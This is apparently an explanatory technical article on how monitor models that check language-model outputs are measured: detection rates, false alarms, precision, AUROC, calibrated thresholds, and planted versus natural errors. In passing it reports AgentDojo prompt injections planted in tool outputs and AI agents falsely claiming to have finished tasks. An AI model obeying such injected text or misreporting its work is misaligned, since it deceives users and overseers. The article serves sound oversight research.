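# How task and model choice affect the detection rates of monitor models

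## What a monitor model does and how its detection rate is measured

A monitor model checks the outputs of another language model, called the answering model, and flags those that look wrong or unsafe. The monitor may be a large language model or a much smaller classifier. The system can send a flagged answer to a person for review, send it to a stronger model for a second attempt, or withhold it. Developers also use monitors during training, where there are far more outputs to grade than human experts could read. Some authors call the answering model the generator, task model or solver, and the monitor the verifier, judge or checker.

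The usual measure of a monitor is its detection rate, the share of wrong or unsafe outputs that it flags. This rate is hard to interpret on its own.

### One table and five rates

Suppose a model answers 1,000 exam questions and gets 200 wrong. A monitor reads all 1,000 answers and flags 150, of which 100 are wrong. It has therefore missed 100 wrong answers and flagged 50 correct ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
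|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 750 | 850 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Five rates come straight out of this table (for safety monitoring, read "unsafe" for "wrong"):

- The error rate, π, is the share of all outputs that are wrong: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- The detection rate, D, is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags: 100 of 200, or 50%. Other names for it are recall and sensitivity.
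- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good outputs that the monitor flags: 50 of 800, or 6.25%.
- The flag rate, f, is the share of all outputs that the monitor flags, good and bad together: 150 of 1,000, or 15%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong: 100 of 150, or 67%.

Detection rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have the same 100 caught errors on top. They differ in what stands underneath, all the errors in one case and all the flags in the other. The rates also constrain each other. Every flag lands on either a bad output or a good one, so

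f = πD + (1 − π)F

which here is 10% + 5% = 15%. Precision is the first of those two terms divided by the whole, πD / f. Anyone who knows three of the quantities can usually work out the others, which is useful when a paper reports only some of them. The flag rate also sets a ceiling on detection, since 150 flags cannot cover 200 errors.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of monitors that look for made-up references, puts the best independent monitor at about 16% precision when 2% of the references are false, which means roughly five out of six flags would be false alarms.

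### Scores, thresholds and summary measures

Many monitors produce a score instead of a verdict, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an output is flagged. Suppose the exam monitor gives each answer a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.8 produced the table above. With the same monitor and the same answers, lowering the threshold to 0.6 might yield 300 flags, 150 of them on wrong answers. The detection rate would rise from 50% to 75%, the false-alarm rate would rise from 6.25% to 18.75%, and precision would fall to 50%.

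AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a monitor's performance without picking a threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn bad output gets a more suspicious score than a randomly drawn good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every bad output scores as more suspicious than every good one.

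The exam case has 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In 75,000 of them, the monitor flagged only the wrong answer, so it ranked the pair correctly. In 5,000, it flagged only the right answer. In the other 80,000, both answers fall on the same side of the threshold, and the table doesn't show which scored higher. Depending on those pairs, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.97. We can therefore infer little about AUROC from a detection rate at one threshold, and vice versa.

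Balanced accuracy does use a single threshold. It is the mean of the detection rate and the share of good outputs left unflagged, here (50% + 93.75%) / 2, or 71.9%, and again guessing gives 0.5. Plain accuracy would be 85%, which sounds better until one notices that a monitor that never flags anything would score 80%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%. (For a monitor with only a yes-or-no verdict, tied pairs count as half, and AUROC and balanced accuracy come to the same number.)

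An average can look acceptable even when one of the two shares is low. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics, therefore also reports a "Balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the two shares, which drops sharply if either is low. The ordinary F1 is instead the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so the exam monitor would get a Balanced F1 of 65% and an ordinary F1 of 57%. A reader can work out the two shares from balanced accuracy and Balanced F1 together. On whole solutions, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 58.9% and a Balanced F1 of 33.6%, which only shares of about 98% and 20% can produce. The 20% must be the detection rate, because *Hard2Verify* found that weak monitors passed nearly every step as correct.

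### Kinds of monitor

The most common monitor is an ordinary language model with a prompt. It receives the question and the answer, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested 15 models in this role without showing them the answer key.

Other monitors are trained specifically for the job. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter open model on mathematical proofs that experts had annotated, rewarding it when both its verdict and its explanation matched the expert's. The monitor checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. On 94 proofs held out from training, the detection rate rose from 51.6% to 85.0%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Some trained monitors, called process reward models, instead score each step of a solution, and a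 threshold turns the scores into verdicts.

A third approach uses a second model's token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so it can be used to measure how improbable a finished answer is. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. In the paper's illustration, one model confidently but incorrectly answers "1942" when asked what year the US entered the Second World War, and a second model assigns that token a low probability. The second model generates no text, so the check takes little compute. Calculating perplexity requires no labelled examples, but setting a threshold for a target detection rate does.

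A probe is a small classifier applied to a model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The experimenter trains the probe to separate the activations for outputs already known to be good from those for outputs known to be bad, then applies it to the activations for new outputs. This requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial service usually lack.

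Another approach uses the answering model's own uncertainty instead of a second model. One version measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Another asks the same question several times and flags the answer if the repeats disagree. Both are weak at catching errors that the model makes confidently and repeats every time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Gorbett and Jana report a mean AUROC of 0.59 for the answering model's own token uncertainty and 0.73 for a second model's perplexity.

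### Which outputs count as "positive"

Papers differ in what they count as a "positive", which can lead readers to interpret a result backwards. In medicine, a positive test means that something is wrong, and much of the work on error detection follows that usage. But Zhou and colleagues, Pandit and colleagues, and Kong and colleagues all count a correct answer as positive. Under their labels, the exam monitor has a true positive rate of 93.75% (right answers accepted) and a true negative rate of 50% (wrong answers rejected). The true negative rate is then the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the true positive rate.

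The names of the mistakes are also reversed. Kong and colleagues count 112 "false positives" for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. These are invalid proofs that the model accepted, so they are missed errors. Its 95 "false negatives" are valid proofs that it rejected, or false alarms.

In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. The paper counts a valid solution as a positive, so its true positive rates of 21.1% to 70.2% are the shares of valid solutions that the programs accepted. The programs raised false alarms on the rest, about 30% to 79% of valid solutions, but they correctly rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. A reader who took "positive" to mean a failure, as a medical test uses it to mean a disease, would wrongly conclude that the programs missed many failures.

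A detection rate also depends on what counts as a catch, because a monitor can reject a flawed proof for a reason unrelated to the flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that research on overseeing AI systems has mostly scored the verdict and paid far less attention to whether the judge found the real problem. When Kong and colleagues also required the explanation to match the experts' notes, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Most published rates are based on the verdict alone, so they probably overstate how often monitors find the actual flaw.

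### The common datasets

Many measurements use public question sets, because an answer key settles which answers are wrong. Six names recur:

- TriviaQA asks for short factual answers to trivia questions, with or without a supporting text.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across a wide range of academic and professional subjects.
- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
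- MATH contains competition problems in mathematics.
- GPQA asks graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science.
- MedQA takes its multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams.

### What monitors caught in 2024 and what they catch now

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, an early benchmark of errors in model responses, built from 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The models made the errors unprompted, and experts labelled every response. The answering models had three tasks: writing a maths problem to a specification, checking a claim against supplied evidence, and spotting questions with a false premise. A later version of GPT-4, acting as monitor, caught 59.5%, 11.9% and 12.6% of the earlier GPT-4's errors on these tasks, while human experts caught 82% to 96%. Monitors have improved greatly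 since then, though newer benchmarks use different and often much harder material, so the figures are not directly comparable. On Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% in 2025, against GPT-4.1's 58.9%. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 was catching 73.3% of the invalid university-level proofs in the test by Kong and colleagues, with false alarms on 21.1% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 37.9%, with false alarms on 3.6%. Those proofs were deliberately hard, as the selection favoured ones on which a smaller checker had given conflicting verdicts in repeated runs.

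In the ReaLMistake results, GPT-4 caught about five times as many of the same answering model's errors on the maths task as on the task of checking claims against evidence. The error rates were nearly identical (62.1% and 62.9%), so they don't explain the gap. Kamoi and colleagues also report precision, so the identity from the exam case gives approximate flag rates (approximate because the published figures average over four prompts). GPT-4 flagged about 42% of the maths responses and about 8% of the evidence-checking ones, and its false-alarm rate fell from roughly 12% to 1%. A monitor that ranked responses about equally well on both tasks, but had a higher threshold for flagging on the second, could produce much the same pattern, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't judge claims against evidence. Llama 2 70B caught 83.2% of the errors on the evidence task, but it flagged about 84%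 of all responses.

Gaps between datasets still appear in newer work. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested monitors on legal citations with deliberately inserted errors. On the hardest type of error, every model caught more errors in legal briefs than in court opinions, by 12 to 26 percentage points. Such a gap might come from the choice of threshold or from how the test set was built. It might also be a real interaction, meaning a difference specific to that combination of task and models, or the method may be unable to detect certain errors on any dataset.

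## Choosing a flag rate: how false alarms and the number of errors limit detection

A monitor that tells right answers from wrong ones equally well on two datasets can still catch 53% of errors on one and 23% on the other, simply because the number of flags is fixed and the number of errors differs. Before interpreting a gap between two detection rates, it helps to calculate how much of it the flag rate and error rates explain.

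### What a flag rate allows

In the identity from the exam example, f = πD + (1 − π)F, the second term can't be negative. So πD can't exceed f, and detection has a ceiling:

D ≤ min(1, f/π)

If 40% of answers are wrong and reviewers have time to check only 10% of all answers, even a perfect monitor can catch at most a quarter of the errors.

Random flagging is the baseline at the other end. It catches errors at the same rate as it flags everything else, so D = f. Llama 2 70B's high detection rate on the evidence-checking task was no better than random flagging at the same flag rate. More recently, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. The strongest language-model judge caught 13% of these false claims at a flag rate of 10% (95% confidence interval 8% to 17%), so it may have been no better than chance. A purpose-built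 detector caught 72% at the same flag rate.

When the flag rate is below the error rate, precision is also the fraction of the highest possible detection rate that a monitor reaches. That ceiling is f/π, and dividing D by it gives πD/f, which is the precision. A monitor with 90% precision has therefore reached 90% of the detection that its flag rate allows. A better monitor could add very little at the same flag rate, so the only way to catch many more errors is to flag more.

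People who use the unflagged outputs will care most about how many errors remain among them. Out of N outputs, the monitor misses π(1 − D)N errors and leaves (1 − f)N outputs unflagged, so the error rate among those is

π(1 − D)/(1 − f)

In the exam example this is 100 of 850, or 11.8%, down from 20% before monitoring.

We can also calculate how many outputs must be flagged to bring the remaining error rate down to a target α. In the best case every flag lands on an error, which leaves (π − f)N errors among (1 − f)N outputs. The flag rate therefore has to be at least (π − α)/(1 − α), however good the monitor is. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) proves a slightly more general version of this bound and computes it for several datasets, using error rates averaged over five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For a target of 10%, a system extracting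 structured data could release everything, since its error rate was 3.3%. On TriviaQA, where 44.1% of answers were wrong, it would have to withhold at least 37.9%. On NQ Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, 80.4% of answers were wrong and the minimum is 78.2%.

### One monitor on two tasks

Suppose a monitor gives every answer a suspicion score. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. If we pick one wrong and one correct answer at random, the wrong answer's score minus the correct answer's score has mean 1.5 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

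The monitor works on two tasks. On the easy one the answering model gets 5% of answers wrong, and on the hard one 40%. The score distributions are the same on both, so by construction the monitor is equally good at each. For a threshold t,

F = 1 − Φ(t) and D = 1 − Φ(t − 1.5)

The first comparison holds the flag rate at 10%. On the easy task, this requires a threshold of 1.42. Out of 1,000 answers, the monitor flags about 27 of the 50 errors and 73 correct answers. On the hard task, the same threshold would flag 26% of answers because many more errors score above it, so the threshold has to rise to 2.24. The monitor then flags about 92 of the 400 errors and 8 correct answers, and its detection rate is 23%, down from 53% on the easy task.

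If we instead fix the false-alarm rate at 5%, the threshold is 1.64 on both tasks, because that rate depends only on the correct answers, whose scores are distributed the same way on both. The monitor then catches 44% of errors on each task, but the flag rates differ, at 7% and 21%.

| Held fixed | Error rate | Threshold | Flag rate | False-alarm rate | Ceiling on detection | Detection rate | Precision | Errors among unflagged |
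|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 5% | 1.42 | 10% | 7.7% | 100% | 53% | 27% | 2.6% |
| Flag rate | 40% | 2.24 | 10% | 1.3% | 25% | 23% | 92% | 34.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1.64 | 7.0% | 5% | 100% | 44% | 32% | 3.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 1.64 | 20.7% | 5% | 52% | 44% | 86% | 28.1% |

It is best to hold the false-alarm rate fixed when comparing tasks, or when comparing answering models that make different numbers of mistakes. Holding the flag rate fixed instead makes the monitor look less than half as good on the hard task, and comparing precision makes it look much better there, though neither difference comes from the monitor itself.

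A fixed flag rate works well for comparing two monitors on the same outputs. The error rate is the same for both, so the monitor with the higher detection rate also has higher precision and misses fewer errors. A fixed flag rate is also easy to apply, because ranking the answers and flagging the top 10% requires no labels to set the threshold. It is the natural choice when the main limit is how much a review team can read, provided the highest detection rate possible at that flag rate is reported next to the result.

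Fixing the false-alarm rate requires many labelled good answers from each task. Five false alarms among 100 good answers is an observed rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Over that range, the monitor in the example would catch between 30% and 61% of errors. Two tasks tested with 100 good answers each could easily show a gap of ten or fifteen percentage points in detection rate by chance.

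Published results often give detection at a fixed flag rate. One can then calculate the false-alarm rate F as (f − πD)/(1 − π) and subtract the normal quantile of F from that of D. The result is the distance between the two score distributions in standard deviations, which signal detection theory calls d′ ("d-prime"). It is 1.5 for both of the 10% rows in the table, as it should be. Real scores are only roughly normal, so this is a rough check, but it is much better than directly comparing the detection rates of 53% and 23%.

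The hard task also shows how many more answers an ordinary monitor can have to flag than the minimum Kotte derives. To bring the errors among unflagged answers down to 10%, this monitor would have to flag 61% of the answers, compared with 33% for a perfect monitor.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the error rate or on the choice of threshold, but it averages over many thresholds that nobody would use.

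Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give an exact version of this point. As the threshold falls, the flag rate rises from 0 to 1, and each small step obeys df = π dD + (1 − π) dF. Multiplying by D and adding up all the steps gives

∫ D df = π ∫ D dD + (1 − π) ∫ D dF = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

The first integral on the right is ½ because D runs from 0 to 1, and the second is the area under the curve of D against F. So for a given error rate, AUROC is a rescaled average of the detection rate over every possible flag rate. Flag rates from 90% to 100% count for as much as those from 0 to 10%. (The error rate gets into the average too. For the monitor above, average detection is 84% on the easy task and 71% on the hard one.)

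Two invented monitors show how AUROC can mislead. Monitor A scores half of the errors above every good answer and scatters the other half at random among the good answers. Its AUROC is 0.75, and it catches 52.5% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Monitor B has a higher AUROC, 0.94, but catches no errors at the same false-alarm rate, because it scores 6% of good answers above every error and the remaining good answers below every error.

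At least one real probe has performed much like monitor B. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output tries to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. One probe distinguished attempts in which the agent obeyed from those in which it didn't with an AUROC of 0.922. But with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

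Part of the explanation is that the AUROC compares single attempts, whereas Gao applied the 5% limit to whole cases of ten attempts each, any of which could set off an alarm. If each safe attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten of them would produce at least one 40% of the time. A limit of 5% per case therefore requires a much higher threshold than a limit of 5% per attempt. The sample also had slightly fewer positive cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so the zero is a sign of a possible problem rather than a reliable estimate.

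Gulati and Wunder's own experiment is larger. They had three open models solve the problems in GSM8K and MATH, and each model then judged its own solutions. Their first monitor is the judge's score, the probability that the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the solution is correct. The second is a probe, a small neural network trained on activations from the same judging step. It uses the 32 attention heads (components of the model) that best separated right from wrong answers in the training data. Each monitor flagged the 5% of answers it scored as most suspicious.

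| Model and dataset | Error rate | Judge AUROC | Probe AUROC | Ceiling on detection | Judge detection | Probe detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 82.4% | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 61.7% | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 28.0% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 27.2% | 20.0% | 25.4% |
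| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 18.6% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more errors than the judge, with a median of 7.4. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, it caught 9.3 points more, even though the two AUROCs are statistically indistinguishable and the judge's is nominally higher. The probe's advantage also depends on the flag rate. At 10% it was statistically clear in only four of the six settings, and at 20% it had disappeared for Gemma and Qwen2.5 on GSM8K.

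The ceilings, which follow from the error rates, explain much of the rest of the table. On MATH, Llama's probe reached its ceiling, so practically every answer it flagged was wrong. Its lead over the judge was 2.1 points, the largest any monitor could have had at that flag rate. Gemma's probe detected 48.7% of errors on GSM8K but only 25.4% on MATH, because MATH had three times as many errors for the same number of flags. The probe's d′ was 2.0 on both datasets, and its AUROC was higher on MATH. Qwen2.5's probe does seem to separate right and wrong answers a little less well on MATH at this flag rate, with a d′ of about 1.6 against 1.8 on GSM8K.

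A gain in detection also lowers the error rate among unflagged answers more when the overall error rate π is higher. At the same flag rate f on the same outputs, the reduction equals the gain times π/(1 − f). On GSM8K, Gemma's 22.5-point gain reduced the error rate among unflagged answers by 1.44 points, while Llama's 10.7-point gain reduced it by 2.01 points.

This comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled answers by the same model on the same dataset, while the judge needed none. When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset, across all six cases. The judge beat the transferred probe in five of those cases.

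The paper calls this a joint shift of protocol rather than an effect of the task. The models solved GSM8K with 16-bit weights and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, and MATH with 8-bit weights and a limit of 4,096. Any of these changes could alter the activations that the probe depends on, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Measuring the effect of the dataset alone requires keeping the other two settings the same.

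### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

If the false-alarm rate is the thing to hold fixed, one needs a way of fixing it. Picking the threshold that gives 5% on a sample of labelled answers isn't quite enough, since the sample may have been lucky. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare two ways of allowing for this. Their monitor scores an answer repeatedly while the answering model is still writing it, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. (Low scores are the suspicious ones here.) The procedure goes as follows:

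1. Collect a calibration set of outputs from the same source that the monitor will face in use, and label them. The guarantee assumes that calibration and future outputs are "exchangeable", meaning that if someone shuffled them together, nothing about their statistics would reveal which were which.
2. Run the monitor on the good outputs and record the lowest score that each one reaches. Those whose lowest score is below the threshold are the false alarms.
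3. Decide on the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, ε.
4. Choose the most eager threshold that stays within ε after adding a margin for sampling luck.
5. Freeze the threshold before looking at any test data.

Because the second step counts one alarm per finished answer, the repeated scoring can't push the false-alarm rate above the limit the way Gao's ten attempts could.

The two methods differ in the margin at step 4. Conformal risk control pretends that there was one extra good output and that it set off a false alarm. With n good outputs and k false alarms, it requires

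(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

For 200 good outputs and a limit of 5%, this allows nine false alarms. The true false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 5% only on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. With these numbers, a binomial calculation puts the true rate above 5% for about 45% of calibration sets, though usually not far above.

The alternative is to use an upper confidence bound, which promises that the true rate is within the limit for all but a small share δ of calibration sets. Take δ = 5%. If the true rate were 5%, four or fewer false alarms among 200 good outputs would occur about 3% of the time, and five or fewer about 6% of the time. So the threshold may produce at most four. (Schirmer and colleagues use a somewhat more cautious bound than this exact calculation.)

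The extra certainty lowers the detection rate. In the worked example, the nine-alarm threshold would catch about 44% of errors and the four-alarm threshold about 32%. More calibration data shrinks the difference. With 2,000 good outputs, the confidence bound allows 83 false alarms and the detection rate rises to about 41%.

Very small calibration sets can't support a guarantee. Conformal risk control needs at least 19 good outputs for a 5% limit, because 1/(n + 1) can't exceed 5%. Gao points out that the confidence bound needs 59, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 5%. The outputs have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one. On a benchmark of web agents, Gao's probe had a respectable AUROC of 0.874 but only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. That was too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the only valid policy was to raise no alarms.

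Schirmer and colleagues first tried both methods on MATH, with a process reward model scoring each step of the solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B answered the problems, solving 90% and 26% of them. False alarms stayed within the guarantees. With false alarms limited to 20%, the conformal version detected about 75% of Haiku's errors and 80% of Mistral's, according to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work. It raised the alarm after roughly 40% of the reasoning for Haiku and 35% for Mistral. A more complex method, e-valuator, which uses the whole history of scores, detected about as many errors but raised the alarm later, after 49% of the reasoning for Haiku and 40% for Mistral.

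The two detection rates are close even though Mistral makes about seven times as many errors as Haiku, as one would hope when the false-alarm limit is fixed. But precision differs sharply. If false alarms reached the 20% limit, about 92% of the flags on Mistral's answers would be correct, compared with only about 29% of those on Haiku's.

Detection rates on harmful content differed greatly between two datasets. At the same 20% limit, the conformal monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in the FineHarm dataset and 32% in Anthropic's Red Teaming conversations, where e-valuator caught 54%. Neither the threshold nor the error rate easily explains the difference. But the scores came from different models. A small model trained on FineHarm scored that dataset, while Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, scored the conversations. Because both the task and the monitor changed,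 we can't say how much each contributed to the difference.

A guaranteed limit on false alarms does not ensure that a monitor detects many errors. A monitor that produced random scores could meet a 5% limit, but it would catch only 5% of errors. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the process reward model with Mistral's own token probabilities, detection at a false alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

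One can instead guarantee the detection rate by calibrating on the bad outputs, using the same formulas with missed errors in place of false alarms. The false-alarm rate then depends on the monitor's quality. This approach may be better for rare and very harmful outputs, if one can find enough examples to calibrate on.

### What a new task does to the guarantee

A guarantee on false alarms still holds if only the error rate changes, since the calibration uses only good outputs, but it no longer holds if the scores of those outputs change. Suppose that on a new task all the answers in the worked example, right and wrong, score half a standard deviation higher, perhaps because they are longer or more technical. With the old threshold of 1.64, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6% and the detection rate from 44% to 64%. AUROC stays at 0.86, but someone who reported only the detection rate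 would conclude that the monitor was better at the new task.

Even a small shift within the same dataset can push false alarms above the limit. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies monitors for AI agents' tool calls, reports that breaches of the limit became more frequent as the data moved further from the calibration set. It recommends measuring the shift and recalibrating before the shift is large enough to cause a breach. In its tests, the thresholds also did fairly well on a set of tools they hadn't been calibrated for, but this isn't guaranteed.

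Guarantees on the error rate among released answers are even more fragile, because that rate also depends on π. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, and they missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. In these tests, the new dataset's error rate was above the target, so any threshold that released nearly all answers was bound to miss it.

A comparison between tasks should calibrate the threshold separately on each one and then check the actual false-alarm rate. Using a single threshold across tasks tests whether the threshold transfers. That matters to someone about to deploy the monitor on a new task, but it is a different question from whether the monitor can recognise errors there.

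### When a flag is worth acting on

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose that acting on a flag improves the outcome by g when the answer is wrong and worsens it by l when the answer is right. With precision p, the average effect is pg − (1 − p)l, which is positive only if

p > l/(g + l)

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, measured g and l for one response to a flag. Four open models solved maths problems step by step, writing down their confidence after each step. Theron cut solutions off immediately after the first mistake, inserted a confidence of either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. The gain g is how much the 10% tag changed the share of correct final answers. The loss l comes from doing the same to solutions without a mistake. In half of the runs, Theron also instructed the model to re-examine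 its work if its confidence was below 50%.

| Model | Gain on wrong steps | Loss on sound steps | Break-even precision | Break-even when told to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 points | 3.5 points | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 points | 13.0 points | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 points | 7.6 points | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 points | 18.1 points | 44.6% | 20.5% |

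The gains and losses in the table are for the runs without the extra instruction. Phi-4's break-even figure of 20.5% is the least certain, because the loss used to calculate it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Now put these next to the two tasks from earlier. At a 10% flag rate, the monitor had a precision of 92% on the hard task, which clears every threshold in the table. On the easy task its precision was 27%, and acting on its flags would do harm in seven of the eight cases. To reach Llama's 56% there, it would have to flag only about 1.5% of answers, and it would catch about 17% of the errors. (Even that only gets to break-even. For the best result, the least suspicious answer that it flags should itself have a 56% chance of being wrong, which means flagging fewer still.)

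These break-even figures are probably optimistic for real use. Theron placed the tag exactly at the first mistake, which a real monitor often won't manage. A monitor that checks every step also has many chances to interrupt a sound solution. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, a solution whose first mistake comes at step six has only a 77% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm.

Other responses to a flag remain useful with far more false alarms. Gulati and Wunder also had models solve GSM8K problems five more times and take the majority answer. For Llama, this corrected 120 of 229 wrong answers and spoiled 28 of 1,079 correct ones. The same formula then gives a break-even precision of about 5%, ignoring the extra computation. Llama's error rate was well above that, so re-solving every problem also raised accuracy, from 82.5% to 89.5%, and the monitor was useful only for saving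 computation.

Human review normally doesn't harm a correct answer, so a false alarm wastes only the reviewer's time. If a review costs c and catching an error saves b, reviewing is worthwhile when precision is above c/b. For example, a $5 review that might prevent a $100 mistake is worthwhile when precision is above 5%. The monitor on the easy task comfortably exceeds that, even though nearly three quarters of its flags are false alarms.

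## Building the test set: which errors, whose labels, and what the monitor sees

The calculations so far assumed a set of outputs whose errors are already known. Whoever builds that set must decide where the errors come from, what counts as an error, what the monitor sees, whose labels to trust and how many errors to collect. Any of these decisions can change a detection rate by ten percentage points or more, even if the monitor stays the same.

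### Planted or natural errors

An experimenter can collect natural errors, which a model made unprompted, or plant errors in outputs that were correct. Planting takes little work, and the experimenter knows exactly where each error is. It is most useful when the answering model is rarely wrong. At a 5% error rate, collecting 300 natural errors means labelling about 6,000 outputs. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the errors that occur in actual use.

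*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared detection of real and planted bugs in the same designs. Twelve language models reviewed modules written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Each of the 42 designs had a correct module, a module with a real bug left by a code-writing model, and a copy of the correct module with one operator changed. The reviewers detected 94.4% of the real bugs (missing 28 of 504) and 98.2% of the planted ones (missing 9 of 504). False alarm rates were nearly the same (22% and 21%), as expected, because the correct modules were the same. Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to detect because a changed operator is a single visible token, whereas a model's own bug is in code generated to look right.

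Planted errors aren't always easier to catch, though. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used reasoning written by twelve open models on MATH, GPQA and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Three small monitors read each problem and the reasoning, then gave a one-word verdict on whether the reasoning was fully correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the planted errors by inserting one plausible mistake into a correct solution and carrying it through to a wrong final answer. The natural errors came from problems that most of the answering models got wrong.

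| Monitor | Balanced accuracy on | MATH | GPQA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Planted errors | 0.865 | 0.569 | 0.646 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Natural errors | 0.793 | 0.542 | 0.830 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Planted errors | 0.852 | 0.544 | 0.651 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Natural errors | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Planted errors | 0.400 | 0.522 | 0.559 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Natural errors | 0.501 | 0.520 | 0.580 |

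For Phi-3-Mini and OLMo-3-7B, planted errors were easier to detect than natural ones on MATH and harder to detect on LSAT. All three monitors performed close to chance on GPQA.

The MATH result is probably easy to explain, since the example in Gemini's instructions changes "2 oranges × $3 = $6" to "$5", which a monitor can catch by checking one line. On LSAT, Phi-3-Mini caught about 33% of planted errors and 70% of natural ones, averaged over the answering models, at apparently similar false-alarm rates. Detection of natural errors ranged from 7% of Gemma 3 12B's errors to 95% of Kimi-K2's. The three answering models whose errors Phi-3-Mini missed most often also generally write the shortest reasoning. Each model was limited to 8,192 tokens, so some of the wordier models' failures may be responses that were cut off before reaching an answer, which would be easy to notice.

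Most of these differences between answering models disappeared when the errors were planted. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini caught 83% of the errors planted in DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 77% of those planted in GPT-OSS-120B's. It caught 81% and 35% of their natural errors, respectively. It makes sense that the rates for planted errors were closer, since Gemini wrote all of those errors. A test set of planted errors is therefore a poor way to measure which models' mistakes a monitor can catch.

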